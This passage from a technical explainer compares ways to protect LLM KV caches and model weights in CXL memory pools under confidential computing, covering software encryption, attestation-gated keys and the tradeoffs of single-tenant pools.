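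Moving data takes extra work when its encryption depends on the physical address. If a page moves from CXL memory to GPU memory, the hardware has to decrypt it, encrypt it for the new address and calculate new authentication codes.

Salus is a proposal for future hardware, and current Nvidia GPUs do not encrypt their own memory. When software encrypts KV blocks, a block's ciphertext does not depend on its address, so the block can move between local DRAM, a CXL pool and flash without being re-encrypted.

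### What an operator can do now

Four arrangements are possible without waiting for TSP products.

| Arrangement | Hardware | Can servers share a cache? | Can the pool's operator read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential data only in local memory | TDX or SEV-SNP | No | No |
| Directly attached CXL memory, encrypted by the processor | AMD EPYC | No | No |
| Blocks encrypted in software, stored in a pool | Any confidential VM that can reach the pool | Yes | No |
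| A pool for a single tenant, without encryption | Any | Yes | Yes |

Local memory is the simplest choice and has the strongest support, but it runs out quickly. The servers in the Texas test had 256 GB each, enough for five caches of 40 GiB with little left over. GIFT makes better use of local memory on a server whose users do not trust the serving software. It reserves a protected area for caches that do not fit on the GPU and tracks which user owns each block, so it does not need to encrypt the caches.

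Directly attached memory extends that capacity on EPYC servers without changes to the serving software. It adds a few hundred nanoseconds of latency, which hardly matters for transfers that take seconds. This setup suits an operator who can send a returning user to the same server. However, the hypervisor may still be able to replay old data.

Software encryption is the best of the four for a shared cache. It works with switches and with devices that have no security features. In Jang and colleagues' design, it also works for TDX servers that cannot use CXL memory themselves, because the servers reach the pool over a network and need no CXL hardware. The operator has to build or buy the software, and a trusted service has to give the keys only to VMs that pass attestation.

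Dedicating a memory pool to a single tenant keeps other customers from reading the data, but the cloud provider, the fabric manager and the memory device can still read all of it. This arrangement is reasonable for a company that owns its servers and worries mainly about outsiders. For confidential computing, a dedicated pool is useful only in addition to encryption, where it hides one tenant's access patterns from the others. The operator must also erase the pool before giving it to the next tenant, and cutting the power does not erase a pool backed by flash.

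Weights are simpler to protect. A developer can encrypt them once, leave them in any pool, and release the key only to an attested VM, which decrypts them as it loads the model. For 140 GB of weights, decryption on five cores takes about 2 seconds, and the encrypted transfer to a single GPU takes 14 to 40 seconds. That is acceptable when a model starts up but too slow for swapping models between requests.
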